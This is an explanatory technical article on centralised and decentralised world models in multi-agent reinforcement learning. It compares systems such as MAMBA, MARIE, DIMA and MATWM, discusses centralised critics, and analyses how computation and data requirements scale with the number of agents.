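# Centralised and decentralised world models for multi-agent reinforcement learning

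## Background: several agents learning inside a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's actions affect the others.

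Learning of this kind takes a great deal of practice. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) gives examples ranging from months of play for Atari video games to thousands of years for the strategy game Dota 2. A world model is a learned simulator, usually a neural network, that predicts what follows an action: the next state or observation, the reward, and whether the episode ends. Agents can practise in the simulator and use the real environment only occasionally, which reduces the amount of real experience they need.

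When several agents share an environment, the designer has to decide what the learned model should predict. A centralised world model predicts the whole system from all agents' actions, while a decentralised one predicts a single agent's next observation and reward, mainly from that agent's own history. Many published systems combine the two.

### Policies, returns and models

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Usually it is a neural network that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in a state s. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from some step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

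Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.997 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 per cent as much as an immediate reward of the same size. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows its policy.

Model-free methods improve the policy directly from real experience, without predicting the environment. In the common actor-critic design, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second network that estimates values. After each action, the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate, V(sₜ), with a new one based on the observed reward and next state, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). If the new estimate is higher, the action was better than expected, and the algorithm makes it more likely.

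Model-based methods first learn to predict how the environment behaves. Some then search through possible futures each time they make a decision, as a chess program does. Others train a policy inside the learned model, and most multi-agent world models are used this way. This reduces the amount of real experience needed, but Egorov and Shpilman (2022) acknowledge in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that their method takes more careful tuning and more computing time per collected trajectory than model-free methods. A policy trained in an inaccurate model can also learn behaviour that fails in the real environment.

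### The formal model of a team

Researchers usually describe a cooperating team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, write it as a tuple (N, S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

- N = {1, …, n} is the set of agents, and S the set of possible states of the environment.
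- A = A¹ × … × Aⁿ is the set of joint actions. A joint action **a** = (a¹, …, aⁿ) lists what all agents do at the same step.
- P(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Ω = Ω¹ × … × Ωⁿ is the set of joint observations, and O contains a function for each agent that yields its own view of the state, oⁱ = Oⁱ(s).
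- γ is the discount factor.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses a slightly different definition, in which observations may be random and may depend on the joint action. As before, transitions and rewards depend on all agents' actions, while each agent must choose its actions based on its own history of observations and actions. Because a single observation leaves out so much, a policy that uses only the latest one can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history, as Amato points out.

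Problems of this form are hard to solve even when they are small. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts four steps. Each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different observation histories. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each history, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies per agent and more than a billion pairs of policies. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a single agent that sees the full state can find its best policy in polynomial time.

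*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) describes a general framework called a Markov game, in which each agent i has its own reward function rⁱ. If all the rⁱ are equal, the agents form a team. In a two-player zero-sum game, r¹ = −r², so one player gains exactly what the other loses. No pair of policies can then be best for both players, and how good a policy is depends on the opponent. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours paper teaches the opponent to play scissors, which makes rock attractive, and this cycle can continue indefinitely.

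### The training cycle

Training alternates between the real environment and the model. The agents first act in the real environment with their current policies, and the training program stores every observation, action, reward and episode end in a replay buffer. It then fits the world model to sequences from the buffer. This is supervised learning, because the buffer contains the correct target for each prediction.

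The next stage does not use the real environment. The program starts from a stored moment, the policies choose actions, and the model predicts the outcome, which becomes the next input. After a fixed number of steps, called the imagined horizon, the program has an imagined trajectory, and it can produce thousands more without further real experience. An actor-critic update on these trajectories changes the policies. The agents then use the new policies in the real environment, where they reach situations not yet in the buffer, and the cycle repeats. Returning to the real environment is essential because the model has little data on situations that no agent has encountered.

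In the system of Zhang and colleagues, called MARIE, real experience trains only the world model, and the policies learn entirely from imagined trajectories. These are short. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, use 15 steps, and Egorov and Shpilman keep to the same number because errors may compound over longer runs. Many tasks pay off much later than that, so the critic has to fill in the rest. The usual estimate of the return works backwards from the end of the imagined trajectory:

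Ĝₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λĜₜ₊₁]

At the last imagined state, the critic's estimate V replaces the rewards that would follow. The number λ, 0.95 in the 2020 system, sets the balance between the rewards the model predicts further along and the critic's estimate of the next state's value.

### Two ways to build the model

The systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google, known as Dreamer, made one type of model popular: the recurrent state-space model. It describes the situation at step t with two pieces. One is a deterministic memory hₜ, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The other is a random latent state zₜ, for whatever the memory cannot settle, such as which of several enemies will appear next. The second version, DreamerV2, connects them as follows:

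- memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The posterior is the model's description of the present, computed using the observation oₜ. The prior predicts that description from the model's memory alone. The observation is available during training, so the program can compute both and adjust each towards the other. Hafner and colleagues give the prior's adjustment a weight of 0.8 and the posterior's 0.2, so that a poorly trained prior does not spoil a good posterior. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and the end of the episode.

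During imagination, the model receives no observations and uses the prior instead. It also doesn't need to generate images, because the actor and critic read hₜ and zₜ directly. Imagined steps therefore take little compute, and DreamerV2 runs 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor. But the agent must also keep its recurrent model running when it acts in the environment, because the actor needs hₜ and zₜ as input.

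The other common type treats prediction much as a language model treats text. Micheli and colleagues built a single-agent system of this sort, IRIS, in two parts. An encoder first turns each video frame into K tokens, whole numbers that point to entries in a learned codebook. A Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, then reads the sequence of past tokens and actions and predicts the next frame's tokens one by one. If x₁, …, x_K are those tokens, the model samples

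xₖ ~ p(xₖ | past tokens and actions, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

so that each token agrees with those already chosen for the same frame. The Transformer also predicts the reward and the end of the episode. Compression into tokens is what makes this affordable, because the cost of a standard Transformer grows with the square of the sequence length and raw pixels would make the sequence far too long. Even so, one imagined step takes K successive predictions. MARIE applies the scheme to lists of numbers that describe each agent's view, and its policies read the decoded observation. They can therefore act in the real environment without the world model.

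The families are becoming less distinct. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which has a Transformer at its core but predicts continuous representations instead of discrete tokens.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent acts only on its own information. If the team learns in a laboratory or a simulator, however, the learning algorithm can use all the agents' observations, provided that each finished policy needs only its own agent's information. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution, or CTDE. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to planning methods for Dec-POMDPs and, before them, to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and adds that it has no formal definition. CTDE sits between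 full central control and fully independent learning, which are both simpler. Full central control needs fast and perfect communication and has to choose among exponentially many joint actions. Fully independent learning avoids both requirements, but each agent then faces an environment that changes as the other agents learn.

The centralised critic is the best-known use of CTDE. Each actor receives only its own history, while the critic that evaluates it receives every agent's observations and actions. If one agent makes a good move just as a teammate blunders, a critic with only the first agent's view would rate the good move poorly, whereas a critic with both views can attribute the bad result to the teammate's mistake. The critic is needed only during training, so it can depend on information that the agents will never have during execution.

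Model-free methods often give the critic the true state of the environment, but when agents train in imagination, a model that predicts only observations cannot provide that state. Zhang and colleagues instead give the critic the other agents' predicted observations, while Egorov and Shpilman give it all the agents' latent states.

### Test environments and the low-data regime

Four environments recur in the experiments. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each learning agent controls one unit and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. That program does not learn, so it counts as part of the environment, and the task is still a Dec-POMDP even though it involves combat. Some actions are unavailable at times, such as attacking a target that is out of range, so the world model also has to predict which actions are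 available.

Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, which must learn to move the body together. In Bi-DexHands, two simulated human-like hands perform tasks such as passing an object from one to the other or opening a door. Both benchmarks have continuous actions, whereas SMAC has a small set of discrete ones. Flatland simulates trains that must reach their destinations on a shared rail network without colliding, on a newly generated map each time. Each train receives its own reward, so Flatland is strictly a Markov game with a common goal rather than a Dec-POMDP.

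Most comparisons are made in a low-data regime, where each method may take only a small, fixed number of real steps. This setup follows the single-agent Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of human play. The usual Atari training run is 500 times longer. For SMAC, Zhang and colleagues allow 100,000 steps in easy scenarios, 200,000 in hard ones and 400,000 in the hardest. Egorov and Shpilman allow up to 500,000 steps in SMAC and up to 1.5 million in Flatland.

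Such budgets measure sample efficiency, which is how well a method does with a given amount of real experience. They show little about how well it would eventually do with more. MAPPO, a model-free method, does poorly in Egorov and Shpilman's SMAC tests, but they say it can solve every SMAC scenario with enough data. The budgets also exclude the computing time used for imagination.

### From single agents to teams

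The first multi-agent systems borrowed heavily from single-agent methods. *MAMBPO* (2021) adapted model-based policy optimisation to teams of robots. This method uses a learned model to simulate short branches from real states, then adds the simulated experience to a model-free learner's training data. MAMBPO's world model and critic are centralised and take all agents' observations and actions as input, while the trained policies act independently. Its branches are one step long, so the model never predicts from its own predictions. This prevents prediction errors from compounding but limits how much simulated experience the model can provide.

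*Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, found that most methods of the time used the model to save samples, as a single-agent method would, and did not address what is specific to teams. It reported that MAMBPO improved sample efficiency in experiments. In the same year, Egorov and Shpilman's system, MAMBA, extended DreamerV2 to any number of agents by giving each its own recurrent model and letting the models exchange messages. It needed up to ten times fewer real steps than model-free methods.

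The field is still small. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the literature on multi-agent world models "very limited", and the September 2026 edition of Amato's general introduction to cooperative learning still describes the vast majority of methods as model-free.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in MARIE, described a dilemma that is central to much of the later work. A joint model captures how the agents depend on one another, but the space it has to cover grows exponentially with their number. A model of one agent's surroundings stays small but is non-stationary, because other agents keep intervening in ways it cannot predict. MARIE predicts locally and gives each local model a summary of what all the agents are doing. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead uses a joint predictor that takes in every agent's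 state and action during training, while each agent independently maintains its own local dynamics.

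## What makes a world model centralised or decentralised

Researchers often classify the same system differently. In MAMBA, for example, each agent has its own model, and the models exchange messages. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced MATWM, lists MAMBA as centralised, while *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls it decentralised. Both labels are defensible because "centralised" can refer to four separate choices: what the model predicts, whose actions it takes as input, whether the agents share its parameters, and what has to run when the agents act.

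### Three forms of prediction

The model's output and the actions it takes as input together fix its mathematical form. The simplest joint model predicts the next state of the whole environment:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, **a**ₜ)

Here sₜ is the global state at step t, **a**ₜ is the joint action, and ~ means that the model samples from the probability distribution p. The formula has the same form as the transition function P of a Dec-POMDP, so a perfect model of this kind would reproduce the environment's transitions.

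A purely local model predicts only what agent i will observe next:

oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(oⁱₜ₊₁ | τⁱₜ, aⁱₜ)

τⁱₜ is the agent's history, (oⁱ₁, aⁱ₁, …, oⁱₜ), and aⁱₜ is its current action. The formula omits the other agents' actions, although they still affect the outcome.

Between these two is a local model that also receives a summary of what everyone is doing:

oⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(oⁱₜ₊₁ | τⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, eⁱₜ), where (e¹ₜ, …, eⁿₜ) = f(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ, …, oⁿₜ, aⁿₜ)

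The aggregation module f is a neural network that takes all agents' observations and actions and produces one summary eⁱₜ for each agent. MARIE has this form, and its local model also keeps the summaries from earlier steps.

Suppose an enemy in StarCraft dies only if two agents shoot it at the same step, and agent 1 shoots. A joint model also receives agent 2's action, so it can predict whether the enemy dies. A local model for agent 1 doesn't receive that action and has to rely on past experience. If agent 2 also fired in 70 per cent of similar situations, the local model's best prediction is that the enemy dies with probability 0.7. A model that receives a summary can predict as well as the joint model if f has learned to pass on agent 2's action.

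Most systems apply these formulas to learned latent states instead of raw states and observations. The reward function can also take a different form from the rest of the model. In MAZero, from Liu, Ye and colleagues' *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024), each agent has its own latent state and dynamics, but a single function predicts the team's reward from all the latent states and the joint action.

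### The four choices

**What the model predicts.** A joint model can predict the global state or all agents' observations. *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for predicting the state, as its system DIMA does. It objects that earlier multi-agent models learn transitions between joint observations, although in a Dec-POMDP the state determines what happens next. The difference matters when something important, such as an approaching enemy, is outside every agent's view. But a state model must be trained on recordings of the true state, which are easier to get from a simulator than from a team of real robots. It also needs an extra decoder to produce the observations that the policies still act on.

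*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), a system for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, uses a joint model that builds its state from both players' observations and actions. The model leaves out the game's own state. This loses no information if, as Holeček and Lisý assume, the two players' histories together identify the true history of the game.

**Whose actions it uses.** Holeček and Lisý also ran a small experiment comparing a model that receives both players' actions with one that receives only one player's. They used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the reward doubles whenever either player chooses paper, so rock earns 0 against rock, −2 against paper and 1 against scissors. The model that received both actions learned the payoffs perfectly, which is unsurprising with only nine combinations. The error of the model that received one action rose during training,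 above its level at random initialisation. Holeček and Lisý call this second model a "joint-system model", because it describes the game together with a particular opponent, and use "environment model" only for a model that receives both actions.

**Whether agents share parameters.** MAMBA, MARIE, MATWM and MAZero use one set of network weights for all agents, so every agent's experience helps train the same model. Such a network may need a way to tell the agents apart. MATWM does this by renumbering their actions. If the first agent's actions are 0, 1 and 2, the next agent's are 3, 4 and 5. In SeqWM, Zhao and colleagues instead train a separate model for each robot so that the models are easier to distribute across physical machines. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) also gives each agent its own parameters, but its models receive messages from the other agents.

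When the agents act, MARIE and DIMA need only their policies. A MAMBA agent must also run its world model and update it with the other agents' latent states and actions. Each latent state consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, so a message takes 160 bits. Egorov and Shpilman regard this communication as natural in a cooperative team, and they assume that agents can observe one another's actions directly. Zhang and colleagues object in the MARIE paper that tying the policy to the world model makes MAMBA and MAZero slower when they act.

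The table applies these choices to ten systems, two of which have not come up yet. MABL (Venugopal, Milani and colleagues, 2023) has global and local latent variables. DMAWM (*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, 2026) has a module for each agent and a shared module for the environment.

| System | What it predicts | Whose actions it uses | Parameters | What runs when agents act |
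|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATWM | One agent's next latent state | That agent's | Shared | Local model, teammate predictor and policy |
| MAMBA | Each agent's next latent state | All agents' | Shared | Local models and policies, with messages |
| MARIE | Each agent's next observation | Its own, plus a summary of all agents' | Shared | Policy |
| MAZero | Each agent's next latent state | Its own, plus a summary of all agents' | Shared | Encoder and policy; the full model if agents search ahead |
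| SeqWM | Each agent's next latent state | Its own and those of agents earlier in the sequence | Separate | Local models and planners, with messages |
| DIMA | Next global state | All agents', one at a time | One joint model | Policy |
| MABL | Global and local latent states | All agents', during training | Global and local levels | Local level and policy |
| DMAWM | All agents' next latent states | All agents' | One environment module and several agent modules | Agent modules and policies |
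| MA-JEPA | An encoding of each agent's next observation | All agents' | One joint predictor and a shared local model | Local model and policy |
| NashDreamer | Joint latent state, decoded into both players' observations | Both players' | One joint model and a history encoder | History encoder and policy |

### Conflicting labels

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe MAMBA, MAZero and MARIE as decentralised. All three make a separate prediction for each agent, so the label is correct if it refers to what the model predicts, but not if it refers to the information used, because all three pass information between agents while the model runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this in the same paper, writing that the three systems "model individual agent dynamics separately" with the help of communication or aggregation, and later that the systems learn transitions in the joint observation and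 action space. Zhang, Bai and Zhang use a more precise label in their conference slides on DIMA: "Decentralized modeling with CTDE principle".

Other papers distinguish centralised from decentralised models differently. The comparison in the MATWM paper lists MAMBA as centralised, MARIE as a hybrid and MATWM itself as decentralised, which roughly reflects how much information the agents' models exchange. Liu and colleagues call MAZero a centralised model in their abstract and an "individual-dynamic model" in the main text. Toledo and Prorok (2024), in *CoDreamer*, describe their communicating models as decentralised, but Zhao and colleagues cite CoDreamer as an example of the centralised approach. Zhao and colleagues also say that early decentralised methods overlooked the coupling between agents, citing MAMBA, but this is wrong about MAMBA because every update of an agent's memory uses all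 the agents' latent states and actions.

These disagreements make it risky to judge centralisation by a benchmark result. For example, DIMA outperforms MAMBA and MARIE on simulated robots, but it differs from them in its prediction target, its network architecture and the information its critic receives. The result alone is not enough to tell which of these differences matters. The rock-paper-scissors experiment is far simpler and supports a narrower conclusion, but that conclusion is clearer because the experiment changes only the model's access to actions.

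### Three borderline designs

One can test an unclear case by keeping agent i's history and action fixed while changing what another agent observes or does at the same step. If the model's prediction for agent i can change, the model uses joint information. Otherwise, its prediction is local.

MATWM trains one shared network on equal amounts of experience from every agent and runs it separately for each agent. Each prediction uses only that agent's latent states and actions, so a change in a teammate's current action does not affect it. The model is therefore decentralised even though it has only one network. SeqWM gives each agent its own network, but the model is centralised because each network receives information from the agents before it in the sequence, and its predictions can change with those agents' actions.

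MATWM also has a module that predicts what an agent's teammates will do. When making a prediction, the module uses only the information available to that agent. In the StarCraft example, it could learn that agent 2 fires 70 per cent of the time in situations like this one, but it could not determine whether agent 2 is about to fire now. MATWM gives these predictions to the policy, which can help it to coordinate. The world model remains decentralised because the next latent state still depends on the agent's own data.

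In the remaining case, the agents need the joint model only during training. *MA-Dreamer* (2022) trains a local model for each agent and a global one, and leaves out the global model when it evaluates the policies. DIMA, DMAWM and MA-JEPA also drop their joint component at this point. All these joint components are centralised during training under the test above, but the finished policies can act on local information. Whether a world model is called centralised or decentralised is therefore a poor guide to how much the agents must communicate later. DIMA has a centralised model and needs no messages when the agents act, whereas MAMBA, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call decentralised, needs them at every step.

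The policies must not learn to depend on information that is lost when the joint model is dropped. In MA-JEPA, for instance, the joint predictor supplies an encoding of the next observation, and each agent's local model turns it into the state that the policy takes as input. Kaplowitz and colleagues use the same local step when the agents act on real observations.

### World models and centralised critics

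A centralised critic also receives information from every agent, but it estimates returns under the current policies instead of predicting what happens next. Either type of critic can be used with either type of world model. MARIE combines local predictions with a centralised critic, and a team could also train in a joint model with a local critic for each agent.

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of critic in model-free learning. In both cases, each policy uses only its own agent's history. A centralised critic estimates Q(**τ**, **a**), the expected return given all agents' histories **τ** and their joint action **a**. A local critic estimates Qⁱ(τⁱ, aⁱ) from one agent's history and action. Lyu and colleagues proved that a fully trained local critic equals the average of the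 centralised one over everything the other agents may have observed and done:

Qⁱ(τⁱ, aⁱ) = E[Q(**τ**, **a**) | τⁱ, aⁱ]

As a result, both critics give the policy the same update on average. The centralised critic's update has at least as much variance as the decentralised critic's, because the centralised estimate depends on what the other agents happened to do.

In their Morning Game, two agents prepare breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent picks its drink at random, a centralised critic values the first agent's choice of cereal at 3 half the time and at 0 the other half, while a local critic always values it at 1.5. Both critics value cereal above pickles on average, but the local critic does so more consistently.

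The same equality implies that a centralised critic does not solve coordination problems by itself. In the Climb Game, two agents earn 11 if both choose the first of three actions, but mismatched choices can earn them −30. Against a partner who acts at random, the first action earns −6.3 on average and the third earns 3.7. A centralised critic can learn that choosing the first action together earns 11, but each agent's policy is still updated according to what its partner usually does. In the experiments, agents with either type of critic settled on the third action, which earns them 5.

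These results assume critics that have finished learning. During training, the local critic is at a disadvantage. In the Morning Game, its target for cereal switches between 3 and 0, while a centralised critic has a fixed target for each combination. If the second agent starts to choose milk 90 per cent of the time, the correct local value rises from 1.5 to 2.7, and the local critic must learn the new value. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a bias-variance trade-off in which local critics tend to have more biased estimates and centralised critics cause noisier policy updates. The two performed similarly in most of their test environments, including SMAC. Local critics did better in several navigation tasks, and their advantage in a pursuit task grew as the grid expanded from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

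*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to critics that receive the true state. A critic that uses the state alone can give biased updates when agents have only partial views, because the state does not record what each agent has had a chance to learn. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories. This complicates one of the advantages that Zhang, Li and colleagues list for DIMA, whose critic receives only the predicted state. The bias may do little harm in their robot tasks, since Lyu and colleagues found that environments with little hidden information are not sensitive to it, but it could matter where agents must gather information before they act.

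World models involve a similar trade-off. A local model, like a local critic, relies on an average that changes with the other agents' policies, while a joint model has to distinguish many more situations. However, the theorems about critics do not apply to world models, because a world model's predictions are used differently.

A critic's estimate enters the policy update as a multiplier, so the expected update is the same whether the averaging happens inside the critic or across many updates. A world model's predictions, however, have to form a consistent simulation. Suppose the two agents in the StarCraft example have local models that each give the enemy a 50 per cent chance of dying. Both probabilities may be correct, but if the models draw their samples independently, half of the time one will sample a dead enemy and the other a living one. Egorov and Shpilman warn of this kind of inconsistency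 when a model predicts the agents' next latent states separately.

When the agents' policies change, any critic of the kind Lyu and colleagues studied becomes outdated, even a centralised one, because it estimates the return under those policies. A centralised world model does not become outdated in this way, because it estimates p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, **a**ₜ), which does not depend on how the agents chose their actions. Joint information can therefore remove a source of bias from a world model that it only reduces in a critic. The main drawback of joint information for a world model is that the model has to learn, from limited real experience, how the environment responds to a very large number of joint actions, whereas the drawback in Lyu and colleagues' analysis of critics was noisy updates.

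## How cost grows with the number of agents

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The size and computing time of a joint model's network usually don't, and the amount of real experience needed to train it depends on how the agents' actions interact. Papers on multi-agent world models often describe a joint model's requirements as exponential without separating these three quantities. In the MARIE paper, Zhang and colleagues refer to an "exponential surge in spatial complexity", and in the DIMA paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues write of "computational costs that scale exponentially with the number of agents".

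### Joint actions and network size

Eight agents with 14 actions each have 14⁸ = 1,475,789,056 joint actions, and a ninth agent would raise the number to more than 20 billion. With eight agents, a model that stored a separate prediction for every joint action would need about 1.48 billion entries for each state. The 100,000 real steps allowed in an easy SMAC scenario would cover fewer than one joint action in 14,000, even if the state never changed and the team never repeated a joint action.

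A neural network takes the joint action as input instead of storing its predictions this way. The input might be 14 numbers per agent, for instance, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Eight agents need 112 input numbers, and a ninth adds 14 more. If the first layer has 512 units, it has 57,344 weights for the actions of eight agents and another 7,168 for the ninth. The output grows similarly, because each new agent adds an observation to predict.

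The network can therefore accept any of the 1.48 billion joint actions, but it has to make good predictions for combinations it has never seen. How difficult this is depends on the environment. If each agent's action had its own separate effect, there would be only 8 × 14 = 112 effects to learn in a given state. If the outcome depended on pairs of actions, as when two agents must shoot the same enemy, there would be 28 pairs of agents with 196 combinations each, or 5,488. In the worst case, the outcomes of different joint actions are unrelated, so experience with one doesn't help predict the others. The space the model may have to cover grows exponentially with the number of agents, but a network with a modest number of weights can predict outcomes across it well if the environment has enough structure.

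The number of joint actions also depends on how many actions each agent has. The SMAC scenario 2c_vs_64zg has only two agents, but each has up to 70 actions, which gives up to 4,900 joint actions, compared with 2,744 for three agents with 14 actions each.

Computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents when a program has to list every joint action. In the example, a network with a separate output for the value of each joint action would need 1.48 billion outputs, and a planner that checked every joint action would have to run the model that many times to look one step ahead. Training in imagination avoids this because the model predicts the outcome of only the joint action that the policies choose.

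### Attention, memory and time

A transformer's attention compares the tokens in a sequence with one another, so its computation grows faster than the number of tokens. MARIE represents each observation with 16 tokens and each action with one, so an agent contributes 17 tokens per step and 255 over 15 steps. Eight agents contribute 2,040. One joint sequence of all these tokens requires 2,040² = 4,161,600 comparisons, while eight separate sequences of 255 tokens require 8 × 255² = 520,200, one eighth as many.

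With n agents and L tokens per agent, the joint sequence needs (nL)² comparisons and the separate sequences need nL². The joint design therefore costs n times as much attention. Its cost grows with the square of the number of agents, which is steep but far from exponential:

| Agents | Joint actions (14 each) | Action inputs | Attention, one joint sequence | Attention, separate sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
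| 2 | 196 | 28 | 260,100 | 130,050 |
| 4 | 38,416 | 56 | 1,040,400 | 260,100 |
| 8 | 1.48 billion | 112 | 4,161,600 | 520,200 |
| 16 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 224 | 16,646,400 | 1,040,400 |

The difference in total computing is smaller than the eightfold difference in attention, because a Transformer also processes each token individually, and both designs have the same number of tokens. In a standard Transformer layer with MARIE's embedding size of 256, processing 2,040 tokens individually takes about 1.6 billion multiplications. Attention adds about 2.1 billion for the joint sequence and 0.3 billion for the separate ones. The joint model therefore needs roughly twice as much computing in total.

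Memory can run out sooner, because a simple implementation stores every attention weight during training. MARIE's Transformer has ten layers with four attention heads each. For a batch of 30 joint trajectories, one copy of its attention weights takes about 20 gigabytes in the joint design and 2.5 gigabytes in the separate one. Zhang and colleagues used an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. Newer implementations avoid this problem by recomputing the weights instead of storing them.

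Separate sequences leave out the other agents, so MARIE adds a summary token for each agent at every step. This requires only slightly more computation. Each agent's sequence grows from 255 to 270 tokens, and to produce the summaries, eight queries each attend to 136 tokens at every step. Over 15 steps, that is 16,320 comparisons, less than 3 per cent of the number for the local sequences.

Even with this design, Zhang and colleagues had to shorten the imagined trajectories to fit every scenario on one graphics card. They used 15 steps for most scenarios with up to five agents, 8 for most scenarios with larger teams, and 5 for two scenarios, one of which had only five agents. Adding agents can therefore mean a shorter imagined horizon, so that more of the estimated return comes from the critic. Scenarios also become harder to compare, because those with larger teams often use shorter trajectories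 too.

In the DIMA experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the horizon at 15 steps for every model-based method, and MARIE ran out of memory on Bi-DexHands. That benchmark has only two agents, one for each hand, but each agent's action has 26 continuous values. MARIE handles continuous actions by dividing each value's range into bins, so each action would probably take 26 tokens instead of one. Two agents with complicated actions can therefore need more memory than several agents with simple ones.

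The time needed to generate a trajectory can also grow with the number of agents. A joint model that predicts eight agents' tokens one after another makes 128 successive predictions for each imagined step. MARIE makes 16, because it can generate all the agents' next observations in parallel. DIMA adds one agent's action at a time while it refines a prediction of the global state. It runs its network four times per imagined step for two agents and n times for n > 2 agents, so its running time also grows with the size of the team.

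Zhang, Li and colleagues nevertheless describe DIMA's modelling difficulty as linear in the number of agents, and an ordinary joint model's as exponential, based on a count of possible combinations. If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions per agent, an ordinary joint model has to compress information from a space of size |S| × |A|ⁿ × |S|, while each of DIMA's refinement steps deals with a space of size |S| × |A| × |S|. With eight agents and 14 actions, the number of action combinations falls from 1.48 billion to 14 per step. Like the claim about joint models, the claim about DIMA concerns the size of the space to be covered, and it holds only if the partly refined state carries forward whatever matters about the actions already added.

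In models where agents exchange messages, the agents do part of the computation themselves. Egorov and Shpilman calculate that, with n agents, a MAMBA agent needs on the order of n² operations per attention layer if it processes everyone's messages alone. This falls to the order of n if each agent computes one part and sends the result to the others. For 100 agents, sharing the work reduces the comparisons per agent from about 10,000 to about 100, but the agents have to exchange additional vectors at every attention step.

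### How much data a joint model needs

The clearest case for exponential growth in the data needed as agents are added comes from the theory of Markov games. In *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) analysed algorithms that learn a joint model by counting. For each state and joint action, these algorithms record how often each next state followed and use the proportions as transition probabilities. They then plan in the estimated model, with a bonus for joint actions that the players have rarely tried, and play the resulting policies for another episode.

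With m players, this method finds an approximate equilibrium after a number of episodes on the order of

H⁴S² × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₘ) / ε²

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and Aᵢ the number of actions of player i. An equilibrium is a set of policies that no player can improve on by changing only its own, and ε is how much a player could still gain by doing so. The product of the action counts appears because the program treats each joint action separately. Trying one joint action tells it nothing about the next, and an estimate based on t trials has an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t.

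The product is not inherent in learning to play well. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, proved a bound that depends only on A, the largest number of actions that any one player has:

H⁵SA / ε²

In V-learning, each player stores a single value for each state and chooses its actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs may change in any way. Each player needs only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. For eight players with 14 actions each, the factor of 1.48 billion becomes 14. For a stronger kind of equilibrium, discussed below, the factor is A², or 196.

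V-learning's low data requirement may not carry over to a decentralised world model, because V-learning is model-free, so the players never learn what a joint action does. Liu, Yu and colleagues also proved a lower bound for two-player games in which the program must explore without seeing any rewards and receives the reward function only afterwards. If the players have A and B actions, every method in this setting needs at least on the order of H²SAB/ε² episodes on some games, so dependence on the product AB is unavoidable. When the program can see the rewards, the known lower bound contains the sum A + B instead.

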